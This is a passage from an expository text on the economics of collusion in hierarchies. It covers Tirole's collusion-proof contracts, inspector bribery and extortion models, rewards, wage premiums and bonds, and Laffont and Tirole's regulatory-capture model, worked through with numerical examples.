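Under a collusion-proof contract, nobody pays a bribe, but the possibility of bribery affects everybody's pay. An investigator who found no bribes in Tirole's factory might therefore wrongly conclude that collusion was not a problem there.

Tirole also observed that many real organisations don't ask for information that they expect supervisors to distort to cover for the people below them. Owners seldom ask a foreman how hard each worker tries, and contractors hardly ever ask a subcontractor about the efforts of the subcontractor's staff. Detected cases of collusion therefore understate its influence. Someone examining a supervisor can look for questions that the principal has stopped asking and for pay that doesn't change with the supervisor's reports. Both are easier to find than a bribe, though neither proves that there is a problem, since flat pay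 may simply suit a supervisor who hates risk.

Colluders do not necessarily have spare money that would attract an auditor's attention. Tirole pointed out that an owner who expects the supervisor and the worker to collude will lower their official pay until they are no better off than they would be elsewhere. The owner bears the loss through weaker incentives and less effort.

### Favours in factories and offices

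Tirole supported the model with evidence from sociologists who had spent time inside organisations. This included the foremen mentioned earlier and Crozier's finding that technical engineers in the French tobacco monopoly protected the privileges of the maintenance workers under them. Crozier thought that in many cases common sense, and even the general interest, would lead a controller to falsify information so that the group could reach adequate results. A supervisor like this might sincerely deny having colluded.

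The 1986 article also uses Melville Dalton's *Men Who Manage* (1959), an account of American firms by a sociologist who had worked in them. Dalton described cliques in which a manager hid subordinates' mistakes and the subordinates warned the manager of threats to his position. In one plant, head office ordered surprise counts of spare parts to stop departments from hoarding them. The counting staff told the departments in advance when they would come and which route they would take, so that the departments could hide surplus parts. The staff could then report accurately on what they had seen.

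Hardly any of these favours are money. Tirole's explanation is that money leaves evidence. If a contractor pays an official in cash, or a doctoral student pays an adviser, anyone who finds out knows what it means. Other favours are harder to interpret:

| Who gives | Who receives | Favour |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Foreman | Fewer complaints and strikes; blame for problems goes to higher management |
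| Defence contractor | Officials who dealt with it | Later jobs; the contractor takes responsibility for the officials' failures |
| Public firm | Government | Votes and no strikes |
| Doctoral student | Adviser | Research done for the adviser |
| Supervisor | Agent | Better grades, promotion, renewed contracts |

Sometimes the principal can see the favour but do nothing about it, because a defence contractor who hires a former official can always say that the official is very talented, and sometimes this will be true. Favours also go in both directions. Tirole cites a study of weapons procurement that found that many companies received attractive new contracts after plainly unsatisfactory work. Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, credits the sociologist Alvin Gouldner with showing that supervisors and subordinates also bargain with rules, since either side can insist on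 a rule or agree to ignore it.

The sociologists found that supervisors often take the side of the people they watch and that both gain from it. They studied only a few organisations in depth, so their evidence cannot show how common this is in general. The evidence also fits other explanations. In Tirole's examples, a colonel who defends a regiment or a teacher who defends a class may act out of loyalty and expect nothing in return. Tirole counted affection and respect among the hidden transfers, so his theory still covers these cases, but this makes it harder to contradict.

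### Who enforces a secret agreement?

No court will enforce a side contract, so the supervisor has no legal remedy if the worker receives the higher wage and then keeps the whole 3.8. Most models, including Tirole's, assume that the parties keep the deal. Açıkgöz acknowledges that static models, which cover a single encounter, leave enforcement out, and adds that in practice repeated dealings enforce the deal because each side can punish the other next time.

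Tirole explained why this kind of enforcement favours the agent over the principal. The worker knows how hard they worked and usually what the supervisor saw, so they can tell at once whether the supervisor kept its word. The owner, who sees neither, would need a very long record of reports to judge whether the supervisor was loyal. Supervisors also tend to spend longer with the people below them than with those above, who change jobs more often, so one remedy is to keep appointments short. Where the people at the top stay longest, Tirole expected the principal and supervisor to collude against the agent instead, as they might against conscripts or defendants, who are there only briefly.

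A principal can exploit a side contract that is hard to enforce. In *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing*, Felli and Hortala-Vallve model a supervisor who can break the secret agreement at some cost and report it. To propose a deal, the agent has to reveal something, such as the existence of an information rent to share. The principal promises to transfer that rent to the supervisor if the supervisor reports what it learned. An agent who expects this will not start negotiating, so the principal prevents collusion without paying anything. The paper compares such supervisors to the *pentiti*, the Mafia members who gave evidence against their associates. The scheme needs a supervisor willing to betray the agent, and supervisors are least willing to do so in long relationships, where collusion is most likely.

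A deal can also fail because the two parties don't know enough about each other to agree on a price. This difficulty doesn't arise in Tirole's state 4, where both know that productivity is high and that the proof exists. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, studied colluders who each have private information and may therefore misjudge what the other would accept. They observed that the standard theory had assumed either that agents cannot enforce agreements among themselves or that the principal can block such agreements for free. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, then proved a version of the collusion-proofness principle for several people who have related private information and share a public good. The principal still loses nothing by offering only schemes that leave the group no worthwhile deal, but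 the best such scheme is less efficient than the one the principal could use if nobody colluded. Both models are about groups of agents rather than a supervisor and the agent it watches.

### Deals made before anyone looks

In Tirole's model, the supervisor makes no effort to find evidence. Evidence either turns up or does not, and the supervisor only decides what to do with it. Real inspection takes work, so a supervisor might agree not to do it. Dalton's parts counters came close to this, because they made sure their route was clean before they walked it.

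Bac and Kucuksenel added a cost of supervision and the advance deals described earlier to Tirole's model. When inspection is too costly or too unreliable for the principal to ignore advance deals, it has to widen the gap between what the supervisor earns for a report with evidence and for an empty one. In the 2005 version of their paper, they stated that the principal can ignore either advance deals or later ones, depending on the circumstances.

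Açıkgöz found no such shortcut in a related model in which the worker chooses whether to make an effort and the supervisor checks the output. The following numbers satisfy the thesis's formulas. A worker who makes an effort, at a cost of 12, produces high output with probability 0.8, and one who doesn't always produces low output. Monitoring costs the supervisor 2 and yields proof of the output, high or low, with probability 0.6. Nobody can receive a negative wage. The cheapest contract that stops deals made after monitoring has these payments:

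| Report | Worker's wage | Supervisor's wage |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of high output | 25 | 0 |
| No evidence | 25 | 0 |
| Proof of low output | 0 | 25 |

The worker gets the full 25 even when there is no evidence, because the principal would otherwise be tempted to save the bonus by paying the supervisor to hide proof of high output. The supervisor earns 25 for proof of low output, as much as the worker would gain if the supervisor hid it.

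If both do their jobs, the worker ends up with 10 on average after the cost of effort, and the supervisor with 1 after the cost of monitoring. If they instead agree at the outset to do nothing, the supervisor files an empty report, and the worker collects 25 and hands 5 to the supervisor, leaving them with 20 and 5. The principal pays 25 for low output and an empty report. Yet the supervisor never hides any evidence, because it never has any, and each payment in the contract looks sensible on its own.

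To make this advance deal unprofitable, the principal could pay the supervisor about 28.3 for proof of either kind and still nothing for an empty report. The supervisor then expects 15 after the cost of monitoring instead of 1, and the expected wage bill rises from 25 to 39. Açıkgöz also shows that, conversely, a contract can prevent advance deals and still leave room for hiding evidence, so a designer has to check for both. The designer does not need a separate condition to make the supervisor monitor, because a contract that makes it unprofitable for the pair to be idle together also gives the supervisor enough individual reason to monitor.

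The result differs from Bac and Kucuksenel's partly because the worker here saves effort as well as escaping detection, which makes idleness more valuable to the pair. In an actual inspection regime, the relevant comparison is between what the supervisor and agent would together save by doing nothing and what they would together lose if every report came back empty. An inspectorate is vulnerable on both sides of this comparison if its budget doesn't depend on whether it finds anything and its inspections are slow and often inconclusive.

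## Paying for honest reports

In the inspector example, the buyer can get honest reports by paying the inspector 50 for each proof that a job was easy. When the inspector has such proof, the contractor has 100 at stake, but at a transfer rate of 0.5 can give the inspector favours worth at most 50, so the contractor cannot outbid the reward. The inspector finds proof on three jobs in ten, so the reward costs the buyer an average of 0.3 × 50 = 15 per job. Inspection saves 30 per job, which leaves the buyer with 15 before the inspector's ordinary wage.

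In general the reward must be at least *k* times the stake. Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* derives the same rule, with the supervisor's pay for damaging evidence equal to *k* times the rent the agent would gain if the supervisor hid it. If *k* is 1, the buyer must pay the inspector the full 100 that each proof saves, so inspection is worth nothing. In Cont's model, the principal still gains a little when *k* is 1 if nobody can forge evidence, because it can also learn from evidence that excuses the agent, which the agent has no wish to hide.

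A reward that is slightly too low wastes money. If the buyer offered 40, the contractor could still outbid it by spending a little over 80 to save 100, and the buyer would pay honest inspectors extra without stopping any dishonest ones.

The reward also has to be large enough to prevent deals that the contractor and inspector make before the inspection. A contractor with an easy job would spend up to 60 to stop the inspector from looking, and that 60 is worth 30 to the inspector. An inspector who looks has a 0.6 chance of the reward, so if looking takes no effort, a reward of 50 is just enough, because 0.6 × 50 = 30. If looking takes effort worth 3 to the inspector, the reward has to rise to 55, because 0.6 × 55 = 33. The buyer's saving then falls from 15 per job to 13.5.

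These figures assume that the buyer pays the reward on top of the ordinary wage. If the inspector would accept a basic wage 15 lower per job, the reward costs the buyer only some compensation for the risk, as in Tirole's factory. But many supervisors could not live on the lower wage in a year when they found little.

### Tolerating some bribes

Some inspectors would report honestly without a reward, but the buyer can't tell which. Suppose their share is *h*. If the buyer pays no reward, honest inspectors save 30 per job and the others save nothing, for an average of 30*h*. Paying everyone the reward saves 15 per job regardless of *h*. The buyer therefore does better to pay no reward, and tolerate some bribery, when more than half of the inspectors are honest.

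This is the choice that Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, analysed for auditors. In their model, the cost of tolerance is that dishonest auditors weaken the audit's deterrent effect. In the inspector example the general threshold is 1 − *k*:

| Transfer rate *k* | Reward per proof | Cost of rewards per job | Saving left per job | Pay no reward if the honest share exceeds |
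|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 24 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 24 | 6 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

When a contractor's favours are worth much less to the inspector than they cost the contractor, the buyer can cheaply pay the inspector to report honestly, and should do so unless nearly all inspectors are honest already. But these payments cost almost as much as inspection saves if the contractor can pay the inspector in something close to cash.

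The buyer could try to estimate *h* by paying no reward for a while and counting the proofs. If all inspectors are honest, 1,000 jobs should produce about 300. A count of 210 would suggest that 70% are honest, though a year with more hard jobs could produce the same count. The share may also fall over time, since honest inspectors may stop being honest when they see colleagues profit from silence.

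Tolerating collusion can also benefit the principal for a different reason. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, studied a supervisor who watches two workers and sometimes gets it wrong. When the supervisor's method is unreliable, it gives one of four possible results at random, three of which are false, so a method that is unreliable 40% of the time is wrong 30% of the time. Honest reports can therefore lead to hard workers being punished. Che and colleagues found that allowing a certain kind of collusion corrects some of these errors and strengthens the incentive to work. The effect requires more than one worker, and it makes tolerance the best policy only when the supervisor's accuracy is middling. If the supervisor is very accurate, the principal should still prevent collusion.

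### Wage premiums, bonds and fines

Instead of paying for each finding, the buyer could pay a generous wage and threaten to take it away. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them more than they gained from misconduct. Aidt, in *Economic Analysis of Corruption*, gives a formula for the premium over the outside wage:

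premium = *b* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Here *b* is the value of the bribes to the supervisor and *p* is the probability that the principal discovers them. A supervisor who takes bribes gains *b* with probability 1 − *p* and loses the premium with probability *p*, and at this premium the expected gain equals the expected loss.

Suppose one inspector handles all 1,000 of the city's jobs in a year. Each year, the city reopens all the files with probability *p*, which would expose any hidden proof. An inspector who hides all 300 proofs collects favours worth 15,000.

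| Chance of reopening the files | Premium needed per year | Premium per job | Saving left per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60,000 | 60 | −30 |
| 50% | 15,000 | 15 | 15 |
| 75% | 5,000 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 1,667 | 1.7 | 28.3 |

Rewards would cost 15,000 a year, so the premium is cheaper if the city reopens the files more than half the time, ignoring the cost of reopening them. This calculation covers a single year. An inspector who expects to stay for many years would also lose later premiums, so a smaller premium would be enough. Another advantage of a premium over a reward is that the inspector earns nothing extra by accusing people. But that also leaves the inspector little reason to search hard, because an inspector who never looks has no proof to hide.

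The city could avoid most of the cost with a bond. In Becker and Stigler's scheme, as Aidt describes it, officials deposit a sum equal to the temptation when they take the job, receive the interest on it as extra salary, and get the same value back as a pension when they retire. Anyone caught taking a bribe loses the job and the pension. With a 50% chance of discovery, the inspector would deposit 15,000. The city would have the use of that money until the inspector retired, so an honest inspector would cost it nothing extra.

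The inspector may not have 15,000 or be able to borrow it. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, notes that bonds are impractical when workers are poor, and treats the wage premium as the substitute. Companies can post bonds more easily. The contractors who built the San Francisco area's BART railway had to post 100% performance bonds, and specialist firms sell such guarantees for about 0.6% of the bond a year. However, these firms limit each contractor's bonds to between five and twenty times its net worth, so bonds still favour wealthier supervisors.

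Fines can replace part of the wage premium. Aidt shows that if a corrupt official forfeits the bribe and also pays a fine of the same size, the ordinary wage is enough to keep officials honest whenever the chance of discovery is above one half. The people who detect corruption may also be corruptible, so extra checks can increase it.

Higher pay doesn't always reduce the total amount of bribery. Aidt reports an argument by Mookherjee and Png that officials who stay corrupt may demand bigger bribes because they now have more to lose. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995), an inspector monitors a factory's pollution, and a heavier penalty for corruption can lead to more pollution, probably because the hope of a bribe was one of the inspector's reasons for looking. Mookherjee and Png still concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society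 should eliminate it, which means the principal has to replace the lost motive with legitimate pay.

A government may also decide that honest officials cost too much. Aidt describes work by Besley and McLaren on "capitulation wages", which are so low that only corrupt people would take the job. A tax authority that pays them collects revenue only when it catches a bribe. If few firms owe tax and most potential collectors are corruptible, it can still raise more, after wages, than it would by paying everyone enough to be honest. More encouragingly, a cross-country study by van Rijckeghem and Weder, which Aidt cites, suggests that higher relative wages do reduce corruption in the public sector.

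### How rewards lead to false accusations

If the inspector could fake a soil test, the reward of 50 would give the inspector a reason to report hard jobs as easy. The contractor would lose 100 on each of these jobs. To buy the inspector off, it would have to match the reward with favours worth 50, which would also cost it 100. A reward just high enough to make it pointless to bribe the inspector to hide the truth therefore leaves the contractor with nothing to gain from preventing a false report, and the inspector files it.

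The remedy is to check the findings that earn rewards. Suppose the buyer detects one forged test in ten and, when it does, withholds the reward and imposes a fine. The inspector's expected reward from a forgery is 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the fine must be at least 450 to remove the temptation.

Polinsky and Shavell's *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (2001) works out how large a reward should be when this danger exists. The enforcer in their model can take a bribe from an offender, frame an innocent person, or extort money from one by threatening to frame them. All three weaken deterrence, because bribes reduce what offenders expect to pay, and framing and extortion raise what innocent people expect to pay. If offenders expect to pay $1,000 and innocent people expect to pay $200, breaking the law costs only $800 more than obeying it.

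In their numerical example the fine for the offence is $10,000. If nobody is corrupt, people break the law only when they would gain more than $1,100 from it. With uncontrolled corruption, they do so when they would gain more than $539. The state can then choose a reward for the enforcer and decide how hard to look for bribery and framing. Polinsky and Shavell solved this for two sets of assumptions:

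| | Framing is fairly easy | Framing is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an innocent person can be framed, relative to the chance of catching an offender | 30% | 10% |
| Enforcer's share of the gain from a corrupt deal | 70% | 30% |
| Highest reward at which enforcers will not frame anyone | $638 | $204 |
| Lowest reward that stops bribery | $8,000 | $9,600 |
| Best reward | $638 | $9,600 |
| Corruption that remains | Bribes of $7,546 | Extortion payments of $9,386 |

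In the left-hand column, the state detects 6% of framing and fines the enforcer $10,000 for it. An enforcer will frame someone if 94% of the reward is worth more than 6% of the fine, which happens when the reward exceeds $638. The state also detects 10% of bribes and fines both sides $10,000. A bribe saves the offender and enforcer the $10,000 fine for the offence but exposes them to $2,000 in expected fines between them, so stopping bribery requires a reward of $8,000. No single reward can prevent both kinds of corruption, because the reward that stops bribery is more than twelve times the level at which framing becomes worthwhile. With the lower reward and these penalties, people break the law only if they would gain more than $935, so the state recovers most of the lost deterrence even though bribery continues.

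Polinsky and Shavell also concluded that the state should not punish extortion. A penalty too small to stop extortion makes innocent people pay more, and one large enough to stop it leads enforcers to frame them instead, which costs them more than the extortion did. A penalty can help, however, if enforcers have to work to create opportunities for framing, or if some who threaten to frame people would not do it. A principal who punishes extortion should therefore also make framing unprofitable.

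Polinsky and Shavell add that rewards may lead enforcers to put too much effort into catching offenders whom a colleague would have caught anyway, and too little into work that helps the whole organisation but earns no reward. They think these problems, together with framing and extortion, help to explain why governments seldom pay enforcers substantial rewards except through promotion.

A supervisor who can't forge evidence alone may still be able to extort an agent by threatening to hide it. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) studies supervisors who can hide evidence on their own but need the agent's help to fake it, as a police officer might need a driver's cooperation to swap a blood sample. Suppose a worker earns a bonus of 40 when the supervisor has evidence of hard work and nothing when there is no evidence. When there is none, the supervisor and worker can fabricate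 some and share the 40. To prevent this, the principal could pay the supervisor 40 for reporting that there is no evidence. But then a supervisor who does have evidence can earn 40 by hiding it, and can threaten to do so unless the worker pays. If the principal also pays the supervisor 40 for evidence of hard work, that report brings the pair 80, compared with 40 for reporting no evidence, so they again have a reason to fabricate it.

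The principal can avoid this only by also paying the worker 40 for an empty report, which rewards some workers who did nothing. Khalil and colleagues found that the principal usually does better by allowing fabrication. It pays 40 for evidence of hard work and nothing for an empty report. When there is no evidence, the supervisor and worker fabricate it and split the bonus, perhaps 20 each. The principal pays out the same amount as under the corruption-proof scheme, but a worker with real evidence keeps 40 and one without it keeps 20. The bribe therefore penalizes workers who have no evidence, which the principal could not do directly without inviting extortion.

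This is an exception to Tirole's principle that the principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts. Khalil and colleagues trace it to Tirole's 1992 survey of the field, where he observed that the principle can fail when preventing one kind of misreporting makes another more expensive to prevent.

In the model of Khalil and colleagues, extortion is never worth allowing, because it takes money from agents who did what the principal wanted. Polinsky and Shavell found cases where it is, but they assume that enforcers seldom have the chance to frame an innocent person and that honest outsiders can catch them. Khalil and colleagues assume there are no honest outsiders. Their result seems the safer guide for a supervisor who constantly deals with the same agent, since that agent is always exposed to a hostile report. They add that extortion matters less when the agent could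 easily find other work, and that evidence that is harder to fake reduces the problem, as when a camera rather than an officer records who ran a red light.

### When nobody can check the report

Many reports are based on judgement and give a third party no evidence to examine. *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) cites a finding that 23% of managers in car dealerships had incentive pay that depended on a subjective appraisal. Economists disagree about whether a principal can learn anything from such soft information if the supervisor and the agent can collude.

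Tirole argued in 1986 that payments can't make a supervisor report honestly if reports need no evidence and the supervisor and the agent can bargain freely. The two will choose the report that brings them the highest total payment, regardless of the truth, so the principal learns nothing from it. By contrast, Kessler showed that collusion costs the principal nothing extra when there is hard evidence of the agent's effort, whatever penalties the principal can impose on the agent.

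Sandeep Baliga argued in 1999 that Tirole had given up on soft information too soon. Cont sets out a version of Baliga's method, in which the principal asks both the supervisor and the agent what the supervisor saw, and pays neither if their answers differ. In the inspector example, if both say the inspector saw an easy job, the contractor gets 200 and the inspector gets 50. If both say the inspector saw nothing, the contractor gets 300 and the inspector gets nothing. An inspector who falsely calls a hard job easy gains nothing, because the contractor will contradict the claim. The two also gain nothing by hiding an easy job together, because the contractor would receive 100 more but have to spend 100 on favours to replace the inspector's 50.

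The method works only if the agent knows what the supervisor saw and the transfer rate is below 1. Angelucci and Russo point out that Baliga did not consider a supervisor who acts alone against the agent. An inspector who has seen nothing earns no reward whether or not the answers match, so the inspector would lose nothing by threatening to contradict the contractor and asking for a favour.

Cont found that Baliga's method makes soft information as valuable as hard information only if the supervisor is never mistaken. If some findings are wrong, soft information is less valuable, and the supervisor is useful only if the share of correct findings exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − *k*). This threshold is two-thirds when *k* is 0.5 and five-sixths when *k* is 0.8. When *k* is 1, a supervisor who ever makes mistakes is not worth hiring. The accuracy of unverifiable judgements therefore matters more to a principal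 when the agent can easily pay for a favourable judgement.

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, gave another reason why soft information can keep its value. In their model the supervisor receives the full value of any bribe, but has only an imprecise signal of the agent's costs. A supervisor who wants to sell a favourable report therefore doesn't know how much the agent would pay, and the agent has reason to understate it. A high price risks losing the deal, while a low one leaves most of the gain with the agent. As a result, they sometimes fail to agree on the false report that would suit them best, and the principal can choose payments that take advantage of this.

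When a supervisor can collude with the agent, knowing more about the agent can make the supervisor less useful. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that a supervisor who knows the agent's costs exactly is worthless to the principal, because the two can bargain as if they were one person. A supervisor whose signal carries no information is also worthless, so a signal of intermediate accuracy is best. Their result depends on the agent's costs staying partly hidden from the supervisor, which is less likely after the two have worked together for years. As in Tirole's factory, collusion is more expensive to prevent when the supervisor is more risk-averse.

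Angelucci and Russo asked when the principal should bring the supervisor in. In their model, the supervisor and agent can agree on any report, and the supervisor can also threaten the agent with a bad one. If the supervisor arrives after the agent has finished working, the reports are useless, because nothing the supervisor does can change how hard the agent worked. A supervisor who arrives earlier can make promises that affect the agent's effort. If the principal pays both of them more when the project succeeds, the supervisor gains by promising not to extort the agent, since an agent who expects extortion will not bother to work.

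Paying a supervisor for honest reports depends on a measure of success that everyone can see, such as a project's profit, and on the supervisor being able to keep a promise made in advance. It also fails if the principal gives the supervisor the whole budget and lets the supervisor set the agent's pay, because the supervisor then files whichever report brings in the most money. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found no loss from that arrangement, but their supervisor judges the agent's costs, while Angelucci and Russo's judges effort. Angelucci and Russo concluded that a supervisor whose reports nobody can verify should monitor the work as it happens instead of auditing it afterwards. They found that monitoring and auditing work equally well when others can verify the reports.

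## Reducing what the supervisor can sell

A reward for honest reports has to grow with the agent's stake, so a principal can spend less on rewards by making the stake smaller. One way is to let the agent keep part of what it would otherwise lose. In the inspector example, the buyer could pay the contractor 220 instead of 200 when the inspector proves that a job was easy. The contractor's stake would fall from 100 to 80, so the inspector's reward could fall from 50 to 40. But the buyer would spend 20 to save 10, and would lose money at any transfer rate below 1.

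Laffont and Tirole found that the principal can do better by changing the work it asks for. They worked out how much to change it in a model of Congress, a regulatory agency and a monopoly, published in its final form in 1991.

### Where the firm's stake comes from

The firm's cost is

*C* = β − *e*

where β (beta) is what the project would cost if the managers made no effort to save money, and *e* is the amount they save. β is lower for an efficient firm than for an inefficient one, and Δβ is the difference. Saving *e* costs the managers *e*²/2 in effort, so extra effort is worthwhile until *e* reaches 1. Congress sees *C* and reimburses it, then adds a fee for the managers. It can't tell whether a low cost reflects a good firm or hard work.

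Suppose, in millions of dollars, that β is 2 or 2.5. If the agency shows Congress hard evidence of β, Congress can ask for an effort of 1 and pay a fee of 0.5, which leaves the firm no rent. If the agency finds nothing, Congress has to offer terms that suit either type. The fee for an inefficient firm must cover its effort, *e*²/2. But an efficient firm could accept the same terms and reach the same cost with an effort of only *e* − Δβ. It would then keep

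rent = *e*²/2 − (*e* − Δβ)²/2 = Δβ × *e* − Δβ²/2

Congress must leave an efficient firm at least this much, or the firm will pretend to be inefficient. The rent therefore depends on the effort Congress asks of the *inefficient* firm. At an effort of 1 the rent is 0.375, and it falls by half a dollar for every dollar by which Congress lowers that effort.

The rent is also what the firm stands to lose if the agency reports evidence that the firm is efficient, so Congress must pay the agency *k* times the rent for that evidence.

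### How much effort to give up

Whether Congress should ask the inefficient firm for slightly more effort depends on three more quantities. The chance that the firm is efficient is ν (nu), and the chance that the agency is informed is ζ (zeta). The social cost of public funds is λ, which means that raising a dollar in taxes costs society 1 + λ dollars. Laffont and Tirole put it at about 0.3 for the United States. (The λ in the first section, which measured the waste in favours, is a different quantity, and *k* covers it here.)

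| Firm | Agency | Probability | Gain to society per unit of extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | Finds nothing | (1 − ν)(1 − ζ) | (1 + λ)(1 − *e*) |
| Efficient | Finds nothing | ν(1 − ζ) | −λΔβ |
| Efficient | Finds evidence | νζ | −λ*k*Δβ |
| Inefficient | Finds evidence | (1 − ν)ζ | 0 |

In the top row, an extra unit of effort cuts the cost by 1 and raises the fee by *e*. In the next two rows, it raises the firm's rent by Δβ and the agency's reward by *k*Δβ. Society loses only the fraction λ of these payments, because the firm and the agency receive the money and only the damage done by the taxes is wasted. At the best level of effort, the gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero:

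(1 − ν)(1 − ζ)(1 + λ)(1 − *e*) = ν(1 − ζ)λΔβ + νζλ*k*Δβ

Dividing both sides by (1 − ν)(1 − ζ)(1 + λ) gives

1 − *e* = [λ/(1 + λ)] × [ν/(1 − ν)] × [1 + *k*ζ/(1 − ζ)] × Δβ

The paper's model also lets the firm's output vary, with cost (β − *e*)*q*. Fixing output at one unit in its welfare formula gives this condition. Without collusion, *k* is 0 and the third bracket equals 1, so the rest of that bracket comes from the threat of collusion.

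The next table sets λ = 0.3, ν = 0.5 and Δβ = 0.5.

| Transfer rate *k* | Chance the agency is informed, ζ | Effort asked of the inefficient firm | Efficient firm's rent | Agency's reward for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no collusion) | 0.5 | 0.885 | 0.317 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.827 | 0.288 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.769 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.654 | 0.202 | 0.101 |

With *k* and ζ both at 0.5, Congress accepts a cost about $58,000 higher from an inefficient firm, and the efficient firm's rent falls by about $29,000. The efficient firm is therefore worse off than if it could not pay the agency. Effort is lowest in the bottom row because a well-informed agency seldom reports finding nothing, so Congress rarely has to use the weaker terms but often pays the reward.

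In these examples, Congress prevents collusion mainly through the reward, and reducing the stake adds less. If Congress kept the effort at 0.885 and paid a large enough reward, preventing collusion would cost society about $11,900 per project on average. Lowering the effort to 0.827 saves only about $540 of that. In the bottom row, it saves about $3,500 out of $19,000. Changing the firm's contract matters more when the agency often has something to sell.

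### The price of weak incentives

A contract is low-powered if the firm's pay varies little with its performance. The extreme case is a cost-plus contract, which reimburses every dollar of cost, and the opposite extreme is a fixed-price contract. In the example, the threat of collusion moves the inefficient firm's contract slightly towards cost-plus. The firm then has the same incentive as one that bears 83 cents of each extra dollar of cost, down from 88 cents.

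A weak incentive alone therefore does not show that a contract is badly designed or that the regulator is captured. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper for Tirole's Nobel Prize in economics, makes this point about regulation in general. It also cites evidence that incentives in real contracts can be too weak. Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimated a model of French public transport and concluded that cost-plus contracts reduced welfare because operators did too little to cut costs.

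Tirole warned in 1993 that cost-plus contracts may invite the corruption of government auditors, because so much depends on how the auditors measure costs. A principal who weakens the firm's incentives in order to protect the regulator from capture should therefore check who certifies the firm's accounts. Weak incentives can, however, protect quality that customers discover only after buying, since a firm that bears all its costs has more reason to cut corners.

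### Which groups have power over the agency

Stigler and Peltzman attributed a group's influence to what it would gain and how easily it could organise. Laffont and Tirole added a third condition, that the group must gain from Congress knowing less. An agency can hide hard evidence but not falsify it, so other groups have no reason to pay the agency.

They illustrate this with a plant that pollutes in proportion to its output. When Congress lacks evidence that the plant is inefficient, it asks for less effort, so each unit costs more and the plant produces less. Neighbours who dislike the pollution therefore gain if the agency hides such evidence. If the plant's task were instead to clean up pollution, hiding the evidence would lead to less cleaning, and the same neighbours would want the agency to report it.

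| Group | What it wants | What hiding evidence does for it | Power over the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulated firm | To keep its rent | Protects the rent | Yes |
| Neighbours of a polluting plant | Less output | Lowers output | Yes |
| The plant's customers | More output | Lowers output | No |
| Neighbours who want a clean-up | More cleaning | Reduces cleaning | No |

A group has power in this sense if Congress must change its policy because the group could collude. The group doesn't necessarily benefit, as the firm's lower rent shows. Opposing groups don't always cancel each other out either, since the polluter earns a higher rent when its environmentalist neighbours are better organised. To reduce the neighbours' stake, Congress narrows the gap between the plant's output with and without evidence by asking the inefficient plant for more output when the agency finds nothing. Higher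 output makes cost savings more valuable, so Congress also asks for more effort, which raises the efficient firm's rent.

This result depends on Congress needing the plant. If Congress would let an inefficient plant close, an efficient one gains nothing by pretending to be inefficient, so it earns no rent. Strong pressure from several groups makes closure more attractive to Congress. The list of powerless groups also depends on the agency having hard evidence. If the agency could invent findings, customers might pay it for false ones.

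### One price for everyone

Congress can go further and remove a stake completely. Suppose a railway serves two towns with the same demand, and carrying a unit to one of them costs 10 more. The railway knows which town costs more to serve, but Congress does not. If prices follow costs, people in the costlier town want the railway to claim that theirs is cheaper to serve.

Suppose each town buys about 60 units, plus one more for every drop of 1 in the price. If the two prices differ by 1, the lie is worth about 60 to the costlier town but costs the railway only 10, because one unit of traffic moves to the costlier line. Even with *k* at 0.5, the town can compensate the railway by spending 20. With a price gap of 0.1, the town still gains about 6 and needs to spend only 2 on favours, so only a gap of zero is safe.

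Laffont and Tirole prove that when the difference in cost is small, Congress should set one price for everybody. When the difference is large, which in the railway example means more than 30, lying costs the firm too much for collusion to be a threat. They suggest that their result may help explain cases such as the successful campaign by coal shippers against railways that charged them more than other customers. The uniform price makes people in the town that is cheaper to serve subsidise those in the costlier one, and it encourages some traffic that is worth less than it costs.

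If both towns can organise, though, Congress may do better to keep prices different and let the cheaper town pay the railway to tell the truth. As in Khalil and colleagues' model, Congress gains by tolerating a side payment when it can't verify the report itself.

### Simple rules instead of discretion

A uniform price is a rule that doesn't depend on what the supervisor knows. Tirole argued in 1993 that bureaucracies have many such rules because principals don't trust officials with information that affects other people. Government auctions often give more weight to price than to reliability or speed, which are harder to measure and so easier for an official to assess in a friend's favour. Procurement rules often require an official who picks an expensive bidder to justify the choice in detail.

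In the inspector example, the simplest rule would be to send no inspector and pay 300 for every job. The only loss is what inspection would have saved, net of rewards, and this falls to zero as *k* approaches 1. Rules are therefore suitable when the agent can easily pay the supervisor and the supervisor's information is worth little.

Laffont and Tirole's 1990 paper on regulatory institutions starts from the observation that a regulator that wants only what is best for society can never do better with fewer powers, so limits on its powers make sense mainly if lawmakers mistrust it. In the United States, for example, the agencies that regulate electricity and telephone companies may not pay those companies any public money, so customers must cover all the costs.

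Such a ban can help by giving customers a reason to investigate false reports. Suppose a firm serves 100 customers at a cost of 5 each, plus a fixed cost of 400 or 600 that only the firm and the agency know. If the agency can use public money, it can keep the price at 5 and have taxpayers cover the fixed cost. When the agency falsely reports 600, taxpayers lose 200, but they are too scattered to check. Under the ban, the price must also cover the fixed cost, so it is 9 or 11, and a false report costs customers 2 each, or 200 in total. An investigation that costs them 40 altogether is worthwhile if more than one in five reports of high costs is false.

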